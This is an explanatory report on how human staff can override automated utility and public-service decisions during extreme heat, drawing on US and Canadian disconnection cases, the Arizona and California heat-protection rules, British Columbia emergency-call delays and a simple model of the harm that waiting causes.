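# Human override of automated public decisions in emergencies such as extreme heat

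## What an override channel is and why hours matter in heat

Public bodies and utilities now leave many routine decisions to software, such as which benefit claims to pay, which emergency call to answer first, and when to cut off a household's electricity. Some of these decisions are wrong. A human override is a staff member's decision that replaces the software's output in one case. Overrides matter most when a wrong decision can do lasting harm before an ordinary appeal opens, as it can every summer during extreme heat.

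On Monday 20 July 2026, in extreme heat, the computer system of an electricity cooperative in Grayson, Kentucky, cut off prepaid customers by mistake (Searcy, 2026, *Power outage leaves prepaid customers scrambling at rural electric co-op in Grayson*, LEX 18 television). Customers on the prepaid plan receive a balance notice at 9 a.m. and lose power at 10 a.m. if the account is not in credit. While the cooperative was trying to fix a technical fault that morning, the system disconnected accounts with outstanding balances, and some households went without power for 90 minutes. The malfunction also affected the payment system, phone lines and website, so many customers could not pay or complain. William Rucker Jr., who depends on an oxygen machine, could not get through. The cooperative apologised and suspended all prepay disconnections until 27 July.

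These customers faced an *automated exclusion*: a decision that software makes or drives and that denies a person a service, suspends it or lowers the person's priority for it. It was also a *wrongful exclusion*, meaning that the person had a right to the service. That label is arguable because the accounts had outstanding balances, but the cooperative itself called the disconnections a mistake, and many of the customers had no way to pay that morning. The software followed a fixed rule about balances. "Automated" here covers such rules as well as statistical scores, which rank people by estimated risk or need, and language models, which generate text. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, uses an equally broad definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which includes programmed logic as well as AI.

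*Frontline staff* are the people who deal directly with those affected: caseworkers, call-takers, paramedics and utility agents. Some can *override* a decision themselves. Others can only *escalate* the case to someone with more authority or expertise, where it joins a *review queue* of cases waiting for a human decision. The *override channel* is the whole process of noticing an error, reporting it, getting a decision from someone with authority and correcting the error. Research should cover the whole channel, not only the override, because an agent with full power to reconnect a house cannot help a customer whose call keeps dropping.

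### The five steps of correction time

*Correction time* runs from the moment the exclusion takes effect to the moment the service comes back. It is the sum of five delays:

1. The person learns of the exclusion.
2. The person reaches someone.
3. That someone recognises the error.
4. Someone with authority decides.
5. Staff or software restore the service.

People at home notice a power cut within seconds, but other exclusions can stay hidden for longer. Someone whose payment has been stopped may learn of it only when their card fails at the till, and a caller whose emergency has dropped down the list may never find out. Advance warnings are supposed to help people find out sooner, but they can fail. In 2018 the Pennsylvania utility PECO installed dialling software to warn customers twice before a shut-off. According to energyrights.info, the software logged calls as successful when it had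 never made them, and many people missed the second warning, which was due at least 72 hours before the shut-off.

When thousands of Salt River Project (SRP) customers in Arizona lost power in the summer of 2019, the obstacle was reaching someone at the utility. ABC15's *SRP shuts off power to thousands; customers have technical issues reconnecting* quotes customer Lisa Steen, who knew her prepaid balance would run out at 8 a.m. and tried to top it up at 7:45. The app returned errors, and the phone rang once before going to a busy signal. Customers waited hours for their power to return.

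Once a call connects, the agent sees a screen that lists the account as overdue and may show no sign of an error. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, causes harm at this third step. An agent who notices an error may still not act on it. The EDPS notes that operators may leave an output alone because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (a set of non-binding principles, since archived) describes a case in which hospital software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. The patient found the explanation, but the doctors were still afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

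Utilities can often restore electricity faster than they used to. Ohio's six regulated utilities disconnected 344,589 households for non-payment in their latest reporting year. In WVXU's *More Ohio households lost power because of nonpayment in the last year* (2026), Maureen Willis, whose state office represents ratepayers, said that companies once had to send out a meter reader but can now switch a customer's power off remotely and back on just as easily. Those visits were slow and expensive, but the employee at the door might have noticed an oxygen machine.

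Speeding up the decision alone can still leave a person waiting for hours. Suppose, for illustration, that a person needs three hours to learn of the exclusion and two to reach an agent, the agent needs one hour to recognise the error, the decision takes 24 hours and restoration takes two. Correction then takes 32 hours. Cutting the decision to ten minutes reduces this to 8 hours and 10 minutes. Even an instant decision would save only ten more minutes, because the other four steps still take eight hours.

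### Four ways to arrange the correction

Organisations can use human judgment at different points before or after an exclusion, or they can suspend exclusions. The four recurring arrangements differ in which of the five delays a person must wait through without the service.

| Arrangement | What happens | Delays the person spends without the service |
|---|---|---|
| Human review before the decision takes effect | A member of staff checks each proposed exclusion first | None, if the person already had the service and the reviewer catches the error |
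| Frontline override afterwards | The exclusion takes effect; staff reverse it when someone reports an error | All five |
| Provisional relief | Staff restore or continue the service at once and review the case later | Learning, reaching someone, restoration |
| Automatic hold | A trigger, such as a forecast temperature, suspends exclusions for everyone in an area | None, while the hold lasts |

The EDPS regards the moment before an output takes effect as the critical window for intervention, and review at that point may take less staff time than expected. Ohio's disconnections average about 940 a day. At ten minutes each (an assumption, and a generous one for a simple account check), reviewing them all would take 157 hours a day, or about twenty full-time reviewers across six companies. Disconnections bunch together, so the peak would be higher. The larger limitation is that prior review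 protects only people who already have a service or benefit to lose. For a new applicant for aid, or a caller waiting for an ambulance, waiting for review would delay help.

When frontline staff can override a decision after it is made, the work takes staff time only if somebody complains, and staff can hear facts that the software never had. Where no such channel works, people improvise one. In Louisiana in August 2023, Entergy began disconnecting customers on the first day in several without a heat advisory. WWNO (2023) reported that one customer called the office of Foster Campbell, a member of the state's Public Service Commission, who sent the company a memo telling it to restore that customer's power. Entergy's executives said they reconnected customers and suspended further cut-offs as soon as they found out. Escalation worked in this case, but the customer had to know which office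 to call.

Under provisional relief, a person has power while waiting for a decision. Snohomish County PUD, a public utility in Washington State, has a similar rule. According to its *Keeping the power on during high-heat events*, customers in an area under a heat alert who have lost service for non-payment can have it restored on request. No one has to establish first whether the disconnection was right. Some people who were not entitled to service will get it for a few days, but the utility can still bill them for it.

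An automatic hold needs no request. Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Weather Restrictions* sets out a typical one: if the 6 a.m. forecast shows a temperature or heat index of 95°F (35°C) or more within the next 72 hours, the utility may not shut off service that day. Some Arizona companies use fixed dates instead. The Arizona Corporation Commission (2026), the state's utility regulator, lists three that have chosen not to disconnect residential customers between 1 June and 15 October. The drawback of a weather-triggered hold is that debts keep growing while it lasts and disconnections resume together when it ends. The SRP incident in 2019 and the Entergy incident in 2023 both happened on mornings just after a heat warning or advisory had ended. SRP now messages customers as a heat event ends, telling them the balance due and a date before which it will not disconnect them.

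A hold also protects the large group of people whose exclusion was correct under the rules, which no override can do. Longden, Quilty and colleagues, in *Temperature extremes exacerbate energy insecurity for Indigenous communities in remote Australia*, analysed daily data from 3,300 households with prepaid meters. A household had a 1 in 17 chance of disconnection on mild days, 1 in 11 on days averaging 34–40°C, and 1 in 6 on very cold days. Cooling uses up the credit, so the meters cut people off more often when they most need power. An override channel that looks only for errors would not help these households, because their meters are working as designed.

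### How heat harms people indoors, and how quickly

The body constantly produces heat and has to shed it. *Heat and health* (2026), a World Health Organization fact sheet, explains that hot, humid or still air prevents this, so heat accumulates and the effort of cooling strains the heart and kidneys. Heat exhaustion can follow, and then heatstroke, in which temperature regulation fails and the core temperature typically passes 40°C. Heatstroke is a medical emergency that kills a high proportion of the people who develop it. Heat also kills people who never develop heatstroke, because the strain worsens an illness they already have.

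In the experiments behind *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults*, participants sat or did light activity indoors as conditions became progressively hotter or more humid. Above a certain combination of temperature and humidity, the body could not lose heat as fast as it gained it, and core temperature kept rising for as long as the exposure lasted. During light activity, older adults reached that limit in milder conditions than young adults did. A person above the limit gets steadily worse while waiting, so each hour taken to correct a decision does more harm than adding a fixed amount of discomfort.

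Homes can become dangerously hot quickly. *Heat Stress in Indoor Environments of Scandinavian Urban Areas* summarises a New York study of the homes of people who had needed emergency care. The study found that warm, sunny weather quickly raised indoor temperature and humidity, and that older people tended to live in the warmer buildings. *Surviving indoor heat stress in United States* cites a review of 48 heat deaths in New York City, in which 85% of the victims had been exposed to the heat at home and none of those whose records mentioned air conditioning had a working unit. During British Columbia's 2021 heat dome, 98% of the 619 heat deaths occurred indoors, according to the Government of British Columbia.

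*Air Conditioning in Nursing Homes and Mortality During Extreme Heat* attributes older adults' higher risk to changes in the body, chronic illness, certain medicines and isolation. It also reports that older adults account for 39% of US heat-related deaths, so an override channel that gave priority only to them would miss most of the people who die.

WHO reports that deaths and hospital admissions from extreme heat occur on the same day and in the following days, which is the most direct evidence of how long a person has after cooling stops. Laboratory work adds some detail about the first day. In *Effect of pedestal fan use on serum stress biomarkers in older adults*, eighteen people with an average age of 72 sat for eight hours at 36°C and 45% humidity. Their core temperature rose by about 1.0°C, with no meaningful difference whether a fan was off, at normal speed or at double that speed.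 WHO advises that fans are useful below 40°C, but this trial gives older people little reason to rely on one at 36°C, and utilities little reason to treat a battery fan as a stopgap.

A rise of one degree is well short of heatstroke, and it would be rash to extrapolate the trend to a second day. *Experimental research in environmentally induced hyperthermic older persons*, a review of laboratory studies, found that only eight (5%) were designed to reproduce heatwave conditions. Most of the studies heated people rapidly, by exercise or hot water, and they tended to leave out the hot nights and repeated exposure that a household without power goes through.

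Evidence for the later days comes from the storms of 29 June 2012, which cut power to about 3.8 million people in the eastern United States just before a heatwave, in some areas for eight days. Fowler, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Heat-Related Deaths After an Extreme Heat Event*, counted 32 heat deaths in four states over two weeks, compared with a median of four for the same two weeks in earlier years. Loss of power was a known factor in at least seven of the 32 deaths. Twenty-two people died at home, 20 of them without air conditioning. The report does not give the time between outage and death for each person, so it cannot be used to work out how many hours were too many. The evidence as a whole supports physical strain within hours, possible death on the first day, and continuing danger for as long as the heat and the outage last, but it does not establish a safe number of hours.

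Five of the 32 had a working air conditioner that was switched off, and Fowler and colleagues suggest that some victims may not have known the power was back. Restoring power therefore has to include telling the person that it is back on.

Heat also interferes with the first two steps of correction. The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, reports WHO's danger signs, which include confusion, agitation and a failure to respond normally. Someone in that state will not work through a phone menu. Three-quarters of the dead in 2012 were unmarried or living alone, so many may have had nobody else to make the call. A channel that starts only when the victim complains is likely to be slowest for the people in most danger.

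Ordinary appeals involve a written notice, a filing period, a hearing and a decision, and they normally take weeks. Three weeks is 63 times the length of the exposure in the fan trial. An appeal can still get a charge refunded or a record corrected. For time-critical systems, the White House blueprint calls for human help that is available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs, which is a reasonable standard given how quickly heat illness develops.

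### One error or thousands

A single fault can affect many accounts at once, as happened with the Grayson malfunction and with SRP's technical problems, which the company estimated affected more than 10,000 customers. If staff had to clear 10,000 such cases individually at ten minutes each, the work would take about 1,667 hours, or almost 17 hours for a hundred agents with no other calls to take. Agents would have other calls, though, and SRP said that high call volume limited customers' ability to reach it that day. A repeated error therefore also lengthens the wait for anyone with an unrelated emergency.

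Fixing a repeated error means stopping the process that produces it and reversing the whole batch of decisions, which takes a different kind of authority from an override. The Grayson cooperative used that authority when it suspended every prepay disconnection for a week. Frontline staff seldom have it, but they often see the evidence first, in individual bills that look wrong. Unless someone collects their overrides and reads them together, ten agents can each fix the same fault without realising that the others are seeing it too. Under the White House blueprint, an organisation that reverses a decision should also enter the new one throughout the system, undo the consequences of the old one and guard against a repeat.

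Sometimes the software works correctly but the rule it applies is flawed. California used to bar disconnections only when the forecast exceeded 100°F (38°C), although the threshold for extreme heat was lower than that in 41 of its 58 counties. An agent who reconnected one household at 95°F would not have changed the rule for the next. Jefferson Public Radio's *California restricts utility shutoffs as dangerous heat ripples across state* (2026) shows that changing the rule took about two years. A consumer group filed an emergency request during the record heat of July 2024. Regulators declined to treat it as an emergency and told the utilities to propose something better. The utilities' plan changed almost nothing, they missed a deadline of 1 May 2026, and in July 2026 the regulators lowered the threshold to 90°F (32°C) themselves.

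## Heat deaths after power cut-offs and delayed emergency calls

Arizona has had a similar dispute since May 2024, when a utility cut off power to an 82-year-old woman in hot weather. She died within days, and the state regulator found that the company had not broken any rules.

### The disconnection of Katherine Korman

Katherine "Kate" Korman lived in Sun City West, outside Phoenix, and bought her electricity from Arizona Public Service (APS), the state's largest electric utility. APS received no payment from her after January 2024, and by May she owed $500, according to Phoenix New Times' *Mayes: APS won't shut off power when temps hit 95 degrees*. Until that month, APS had voluntarily held off disconnections whenever the temperature reached 95°F (35°C). It dropped the practice on 10 May, as Priest and Riley (2026) report in *APS settles with attorney general over alleged heat-related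 death*. On 13 May it disconnected Korman for non-payment. The high in her area was about 99°F (37°C) that day, and the temperature reached 102°F (39°C) in the following days, according to ABC15's *Family pursuing justice for 82-year-old who died after A/C turned off*. She was found dead at home on 19 May.

APS says it contacted her ten times by email, phone, door hanger and monthly bill, and once more on the day after the cut-off. The notices described ways to get help and urged her to call, but APS says she never did. The company acknowledged that nobody had spoken to her, in person or by phone, before it disconnected her, and she may have read few or none of the messages. Her son Jonathan, quoted in ABC15's *Regulators APS followed rules in power shutoff of 82-year-old Arizona woman*, said she had signed up for automatic payment and believed it was working. He has also said she had the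 money. If the family's explanation is right, she had little reason to open her bills.

Arizona Corporation Commission staff reviewed the case at the sons' request and found no violation of the commission's rules. Jonathan Korman accepted that the company might have complied and blamed the rules instead.

The medical examiner gave the cause of death as complications of chronic ethanolism (long-term heavy drinking), with environmental heat stress as a contributing factor. Nick Myers, then the Commission's vice-chair, said publicly that the cut-off was not the cause. Her son Adam replied that she would not have died when and how she did if the power had stayed on. The examiner's finding establishes that heat contributed, but not that she would have survived with air conditioning, so it does not fully support either man. The state's Attorney General, Kris Mayes, later took legal action against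 APS, which her office states did not determine the cause of death. Phoenix New Times gives 19 May as the date of death, whereas the Attorney General's office states only that she was found dead that day. If the newspaper is right, APS had several days to restore her power, but neither source establishes whether doing so would have saved her.

### What was automated, and where an override could have helped

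*Attorney General Mayes Secures $7 Million Settlement with APS*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, says that APS disconnected Korman "remotely", which means no technician had to visit the house. APS says it may disconnect customers who owe more than $300 and have missed both their current charges and any agreed instalment. Software could easily apply a fixed rule like that, and Korman's debt was above the limit. But neither the Attorney General, in announcing the settlement, nor APS, in its statements about the case, explained whether software selected her account, whether an employee approved a list, or whether anyone looked at her file. The case therefore shows that a disconnection decision was carried out remotely, but it is not evidence of a faulty algorithm.

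If the regulator was right about the rules, the cut-off was not a wrongful exclusion in the sense used here either. An agent with authority only to correct errors would have found none, because the account showed an unpaid balance, a series of notices and a cut-off date outside the summer ban. To restore her power, the agent would have needed authority to act on danger as well as error.

Even that authority would have gone unused after 13 May, because nobody asked for help. Korman presumably noticed that the power was off, though she may not have known why. Her sons lived out of state and learned of the disconnection only when they reached the house. APS says its advisers answer the phone around the clock, and there is no sign that she tried to call and failed to get through. The process stopped before the second of the five steps of correction, reaching someone, so a faster decision at the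 fourth step could not have helped.

The two remaining opportunities came when APS itself took the initiative. Before the cut-off, a reviewer could have seen that payments had stopped abruptly in January, that ten messages had brought no reply, and that hot weather was coming. The reviewer could have postponed the disconnection and sent someone to knock on the door, though she might not have answered. The day after the cut-off, APS contacted her again and heard nothing. If the company had treated silence after a hot-weather disconnection as a reason to restore power provisionally or ask someone to check on her, correction could have begun without a call from her. This is an inference from the sequence of events, and no investigation tested it.

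APS's Safety Net programme lets customers name someone, such as a relative, to receive copies of their bills and past-due notices. Korman was not enrolled. Her sons said in a family statement that they had not learned of the programme "until it was too late" (Cronkite News, republished by CALÓ News, 2026). Voluntary schemes of this kind tend to miss people who do not expect to need them. A related APS programme gives a friend or relative access to the customer's online account. It had about 13,800 customers enrolled in 2026, according to APS, or about 1% of the 1.4 million homes and businesses the company serves.

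### Why nobody knows how often this happens

Korman's death resembled that of Stephanie Pullman, 72, who also lived in Sun City West and whose power APS cut off in September 2018. Phoenix New Times' *APS Suspends Shutoffs After New Times Asks About Customer Death* reported that the company had asked for $176.84 to keep her power on and that she had paid $125, leaving about $51 unpaid. She died on a day when the temperature reached 105°F (41°C). The coroner attributed her death to cardiovascular disease, with heat exposure and diabetes as significant contributing factors. An employee with discretion to accept her partial payment might have kept her power on. As in Korman's case, it is unclear how much of the decision was made by software.

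In both cases the official cause was an illness, with heat as a contributor. Death certificates often omit heat because it leaves no obvious mark on the body and is rarely the only cause. A certificate that omits heat is also unlikely to mention an unpaid electricity bill. Michigan Public's *He died in a sweltering house* (2026) reports that US federal records show about 1,700 heat deaths a year between 2018 and 2025, while an investigation by NPR and Boston University puts the likely number at about 9,000.

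Which cases become known also depends on publicity. APS suspended disconnections after a newspaper asked about Pullman. Korman's death stayed private for almost a year, until Myers alluded to it in a post on X and Korman's son replied. Maricopa County, where both women lived, keeps an unusually detailed count of heat deaths. Phoenix New Times' *GOP official loses it, publicly blames bereaved man for mom's heat death* includes Korman among the county's 602 heat deaths in 2024, while the Associated Press (2026) puts the total at 608. The Attorney General wrote to the Commission that 138 people had died indoors in the county that year of heat-related causes, and that the vast majority lacked working air conditioning. Her figure does not separate people whose utility had cut them off from people whose air conditioning was broken or who had none.

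*State Laws to Prevent Utility Shutoffs During Extreme Heat* (Network for Public Health Law, 2026) cites federal data showing that US electric utilities disconnected customers for non-payment 13 million times in 2024, about 3 million of them between June and August. Dividing the two known deaths by three million would not give the risk of dying after a disconnection, because nobody knows how many other deaths there were. The published cases also include little information about customers who called, got their power back and lived, and without that comparison nobody can judge whether a faster channel saves lives.

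### Dates or temperatures

After Pullman's death, the Arizona Corporation Commission barred the utilities it regulates from disconnecting past-due households between 1 June and 15 October. The ban would have covered Pullman, whom APS disconnected in September, but its start date fell 19 days after Korman's disconnection. The permanent rules, adopted in 2022, let each company choose between the fixed dates and a temperature trigger of 95°F. APS had chosen the dates, so when it dropped its voluntary practice on 10 May 2024, its customers had no heat-related protection from disconnection for the rest of the month.

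Mayes sued under Arizona's consumer fraud law, alleging that APS had broken it by ending the 95°F practice and by failing to tell customers such as Korman about cheaper rate plans. On 15 April 2026 she announced a $7 million settlement. APS admitted no wrongdoing and says it already met or exceeded the law. Under the proposed judgment, which needed a court's signature to become final, APS must stop disconnections for non-payment on days outside the existing summer ban when the next day's forecast is 95°F or above. It keeps a similar hold for days at or below freezing.

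The agreement also requires APS to pay $2.75 million into a state consumer protection fund and up to $250,000 in legal fees. Another $1 million goes to customer assistance, including at least $800,000 in bill credits for eligible people facing disconnection before 1 September 2026. The company must spend $3.4 million on outreach and programme improvements and add text messages to its warnings. It must also turn Safety Net into an emergency alert system, so that a named relative is told of a coming disconnection by text or email. Shareholders, not customers, bear the cost. The Safety Net changes address the lack of anyone to call on Korman's behalf, but only for people who enrol.

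The two kinds of hold protect different days:

| | Date-based ban | Temperature-based hold |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in Arizona | 1 June to 15 October | Forecast of 95°F or above |
| A 99°F day in mid-May | No protection | Protection |
| An 85°F (29°C) day in July | Protection | No protection |
| Daily work for the utility | None | Checking the forecast for each area |
| How long debt can build up | 137 days | As long as the hot spell lasts |

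APS defended its use of dates by arguing that they are clearer and more predictable for customers across a varied territory, where temperatures can change from day to day. This argument has some merit, since a family can remember 1 June, but few people would know whether tomorrow's forecast has crossed a legal threshold. A commissioner also argued that it was unreasonable to expect utilities to monitor daily highs. Tucson Electric Power's practice undermines that argument, since the company has the same summer ban as APS and told the Arizona Daily Star that it also suspends disconnections at 95°F as standard practice. The case for relying on dates alone weakened further in 2026, when Phoenix reached 105°F in March, more than two months before the ban began.

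A rule that combines a temperature threshold with fixed dates, such as the one APS has accepted, covers both a hot day in spring and a cooler day in July. It would probably have postponed Korman's disconnection. APS would have had to keep her power on whenever forecasts were at or above 95°F, and between 1 June and mid-October, but it could have disconnected her on a cool day in late May.

SRP, which the Commission does not regulate, told the Star that it does not disconnect customers in July and August or when the National Weather Service issues an extreme heat warning. In Phoenix, such a warning generally requires a daytime high above 110°F (43°C) and a night that stays above 80°F (27°C). A day like the one on which Pullman died could fall below that threshold.

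### People already without power when the heat arrives

A hold prevents new disconnections but does not by itself help a household that lost power on a mild day and still has none when the temperature rises. When The Star asked Mayes about such customers, she said she believed APS would have to reconnect them during the hottest days, but that the two sides might still need to work it out. This could matter a great deal because under a temperature rule the utility concentrates its disconnections on cooler days, some of which come just before a hot spell.

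Half of the US states, together with the District of Columbia, restrict disconnections in hot weather, and most of those restrictions last only for the day on which the threshold is met, according to Network for Public Health Law. Few of them deal with reconnection:

- Washington requires utilities to make reasonable attempts to reconnect a customer who asks on a day with a heat alert. The utility may first demand a repayment plan, with payments of no more than 6% of monthly income.
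- Oregon also requires a request, and covers customers disconnected in the seven days before the heat.
- Wisconsin's duty begins when a customer reports a possible threat to health or life from heat and loss of service.
- New Jersey restores power to eligible customers on 15 June without a reconnection fee. They must receive certain kinds of assistance, or certify that illness, unemployment or another cause beyond their control prevents them from paying.

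Wisconsin's rule comes closest to allowing an override on grounds of danger, because an agent can act on what a caller says about her health without finding a mistake in the bill. It would not have helped Korman, who did not call. New Jersey's fixed restoration date removes the need to call during a heatwave, but a customer may have to certify hardship first, and someone disconnected in May would wait until mid-June. The most protective rule would restore power when extreme heat is forecast, without requiring a request or proof of hardship.

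### California's order of July 2026

California has had a temperature-based hold on disconnections for years, and the dispute there was over the threshold. From 2020, the three large private electric utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), could not disconnect a household for non-payment if the forecast for its area exceeded 100°F (38°C) at any time in the next 72 hours. With this look-ahead, a forecast above the threshold for Friday stops disconnections on Tuesday, before the heat arrives. The utilities say that in their experience the look-ahead tends to double the number of protected days.

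In June 2025 the California Public Utilities Commission told the companies to propose better thresholds within six months and to have them working by 1 May 2026. They filed in December 2025 and proposed to use CalHeatScore, a state index that rates heat risk by ZIP code. To build it, the state's environmental health office compared each day's highest apparent temperature, which combines heat and humidity, with that day's emergency department visits for heat-related illness. A place where people fall ill at lower temperatures therefore reaches a given level sooner. California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution E-5468* (2026) gives the levels with the temperatures for one sample ZIP code:

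| Level | Increase in heat-related emergency visits | Apparent temperature, sample ZIP code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 33% | 85–94°F (29–34°C) |
| 2 | 33–66% | 94–98°F (34–37°C) |
| 3 | 67–100% | 98–101°F (37–38°C) |
| 4 | 200% | Above 102°F (39°C) |

The utilities wanted disconnections to stop at Level 3, with the old 100°F limit applying until the index was ready and whenever it was unavailable. In the sample ZIP code, Level 3 begins at about 98°F, so the proposal would have lowered the threshold there by only about 2°F. The Commission concluded that the proposal did not comply with the 2025 decision, which had called for a lower trigger.

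The utilities said that they missed the May deadline because they needed the final CalHeatScore data to test their systems, and that the state did not expect to publish it until the summer. Each company also had to adapt its own software. PG&E, for instance, set its temperature limits by city and would have to match every city to its ZIP codes. On 20 April the utilities asked for six more months. The state released the data connection for CalHeatScore on 21 May, and a week later four consumer groups asked the Commission to lower the limit to 90°F (32°C) immediately.

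The late data reasonably explains why CalHeatScore was not in use by 1 May, but not why customers had to stay under the 100°F rule in the meantime. The utilities had said they could support a low-cost interim threshold of 95°F if the Commission insisted on one.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission voted 4–0 for a sequence of changes:

1. From that day, the utilities had to stop disconnections when the forecast reached 90°F within 72 hours, anywhere in the state.
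2. Within six months, by mid-January 2027, they must switch to CalHeatScore Level 2.
3. If the index is unavailable after that, the 90°F threshold applies as a fallback.
4. A year after the switch, they must start reporting each year on how the new trigger has affected unpaid bills. The reports continue for three years.

The fallback matters because a hold is an automated rule that can fail if its data feed fails. Under the earlier fallback of 100°F, a technical fault would have reduced protection during a heatwave. The new fallback should keep most people covered. However, the order gives no procedure for a customer to get a human decision if a utility's system puts the home in the wrong ZIP code. It also does not require utilities to reconnect people who lost power before the forecast changed.

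The move to Level 2 will not lower the trigger everywhere. In the sample ZIP code, Level 2 starts at an apparent temperature of about 94°F, which may be a higher threshold than an air temperature of 90°F, depending on humidity. Hot inland areas could therefore have fewer protected days under the permanent rule than under the interim one, while coastal areas may have more. In Del Norte County, in the far north-west, the state's climate tool classes anything above 76.8°F (25°C) as extreme heat, so a statewide limit of 90°F would seldom apply there.

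On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) said the 90°F threshold was in place for the summer while it considered broader action on disconnections. Several campaign groups had questioned whether the protections would lapse after three years, and the resolution clarifies that they do not. As of early October 2026, the CalHeatScore deadline is three months away.

### Unpaid bills and the utilities' responsibility

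The California utilities argued that Level 2 would stop disconnections too often, including on days of mild risk, and that this would increase customers' debts and raise costs without a matching benefit to health. In January they called the proposed 90°F limit "overbroad", according to Jefferson Public Radio. They also pointed out that a single temperature limit makes little sense in a climate as varied as California's, which was a reason for using a local index.

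The Commission accepted the last point for the permanent rule, but for the interim it preferred one cautious limit to the expense of setting different limits across the state. It was not persuaded by the warning about debt, and noted that the utilities had provided no data or analysis to support Level 3. Two of the three companies had predicted minimal extra spending, while PG&E expected more manual work. The evidence for Level 2 was also incomplete. CalHeatScore had no data from before 2025, so nobody could calculate how many more days the new trigger would have covered over a typical decade. The Utility Reform Network, which was also pressing for change, had suggested starting at Level 3 and comparing it with Level 2 later. The Commission instead chose the more protective Level 2 and ordered the utilities to measure the debt afterwards. That is defensible because wrongly choosing Level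 2 would leave a customer with a larger bill, while wrongly choosing Level 3 could lead to a death.

Debts still grow during Arizona's summer ban, and customers will have to pay them, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC reminds ratepayers of summer utility disconnection moratorium* (2026). APS charges no late fees during those months. When the ban ends, APS automatically puts anyone who owes $75 or more on a six-month payment plan. A household that could not afford its summer bills may not manage the plan on top of its autumn bills, and the company can then disconnect it. California's older hold has not kept disconnections rare. The three big utilities cut customers off more than 422,000 times in 2025, about a third more than the year before, according to *California Strengthens Protections Against Disconnections During Extreme Heat* (2026) by the Center for Biological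 Diversity, which campaigned for the new rule.

The argument about money reflects a disagreement over what a utility owes its customers. Myers wrote that he would not make companies supply power to people who do not pay, and that a utility is not responsible for keeping everyone alive. He blamed Korman's sons for failing to look after her, and later apologised for any harm his comments had caused the family. Mayes holds that utilities must, at a minimum, keep their customers alive. Doug Clark, the Commission's executive director, made the narrower argument that the settlement contradicted none of the Commission's findings and that APS was free to spend its shareholders' money.

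Someone can agree with Myers that people should pay for their electricity and still favour a hold on disconnections during extreme heat. The company can collect $500 in other ways, including instalments and ordinary debt recovery, and it can disconnect the customer when the weather cools. His objection is stronger against a long ban, because some customers who could pay will delay and other customers may eventually cover the loss. A temperature trigger limits both problems because it prevents disconnection on fewer days.

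### Emergency calls in the British Columbia heat dome

In late June 2021, temperatures passed 40°C (104°F) for several days in many parts of British Columbia, Canada. Coroners counted 619 heat-related deaths, nearly all of them indoors. *Extreme heat events are public health emergencies*, in the province's medical journal, used a different method. It compared all deaths over eight days with those of a normal summer and found about 740 more than expected. On 29 June, 380 people died, compared with the usual 90 to 130 a day. If most of the victims had had only days to live, deaths would have fallen below normal after the heat passed, but they did not.

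Most people who died in British Columbia's 2021 heat dome lived in homes without adequate cooling, but they had not lost power over unpaid bills. Emergency services struggled to reach some of those who called. According to the Government of British Columbia, 911 calls doubled at the peak. CTV News' *Coroners' review reveals true death toll of B.C.'s 2021 heat dome* reports that the service aims to answer within five seconds, but 29% of calls took longer between 26 and 30 June, and 52% did on 29 June. Among the deaths the coroners' panel reviewed, 17 callers were on hold for an extended period and six were told that no ambulance was available.

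Paramedics attended about 334 of the deaths (54%). Their median response time was 10 minutes and 25 seconds, but in 50 cases they took 30 minutes or longer to arrive after the call. If all 50 were among the deaths they attended, that is about one in seven. The figures do not show how many of the 50 would have lived with a quicker response, since some may have been beyond help when the call was made.

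The panel did not blame software for ranking calls wrongly in its published findings. The service had more emergencies than its call-takers and crews could handle, and an override would have done little about that. A dispatcher who moves one patient up the list when every ambulance is busy makes another patient wait longer. Overrides also need staff, so a utility or benefits office that plans to correct its errors by phone during a heatwave should expect the same surge in calls, quite possibly with fewer staff than usual.

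Earlier action might have helped some of those who died. More than 60% had seen a medical professional in the month before, and 56% lived alone. The panel also found a lag between the official heat alerts and the response of public agencies and residents. It recommended that the province identify the people most at risk and set up a coordinated alert system with two levels. The lower level, a heat warning, applies after two or more days above the normal threshold, and officials expected to issue it up to three times a summer. The higher level, an extreme heat emergency, requires three or more days and might occur twice in a decade. Both alerts now go directly to mobile phones, so residents no longer have to be watching the news to receive them.

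## Calculating the harm of waiting

The deaths in Arizona and British Columbia show that delay can be dangerous in heat, but nobody measured how much risk each hour added. A simple model can show what an organisation would need to know to estimate that risk, and how waiting times change when cases arrive faster than staff can review them, but it cannot supply the figure itself. The calculations use invented numbers unless a sentence names a source.

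### The risk to one person

Suppose that a wrongly excluded person faces a constant extra chance h per day of serious harm, such as heatstroke, compared with someone in the same situation who has the service. h includes only the extra risk because people with electricity also fall ill in hot weather, and a household with no air conditioner gains less from getting its electricity back.

To find the risk over a correction time of T days, divide each day into n short intervals. The chance of harm in one interval is h/n, so the chance of getting through all nT intervals unharmed is (1 − h/n)^(nT). As the intervals shrink, this approaches e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. The chance of harm by time T is therefore 1 − e^(−hT). With h at 2% per day, it grows as follows:

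| Correction time | Chance of serious harm | People harmed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 hours | 0.2% | 2 |
| 1 day | 2.0% | 20 |
| 3 days | 5.8% | 58 |
| 3 weeks | 34% | 343 |

Over short periods the result is very close to hT, so the tenth hour of waiting does about as much harm as the first. If everyone in a group faces the same h, the expected number harmed is roughly h multiplied by their combined days of waiting.

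Heat breaks the assumption that h is constant, since risk changes with the weather, the building and the person. If h varies, the sum of the daily rates replaces hT in the formula. The timing then makes a large difference to what a one-day correction achieves, even when the three-day total is the same:

| Daily risk over three days | Harm by end of day 1 | Harm by end of day 3 | Harm prevented by correcting after one day |
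|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 2%, 2%, 2% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 3.8 points |
| Rising: 0.5%, 1.5%, 4% | 0.5% | 5.8% | 5.3 points |
| Falling: 4%, 1.5%, 0.5% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 1.9 points |

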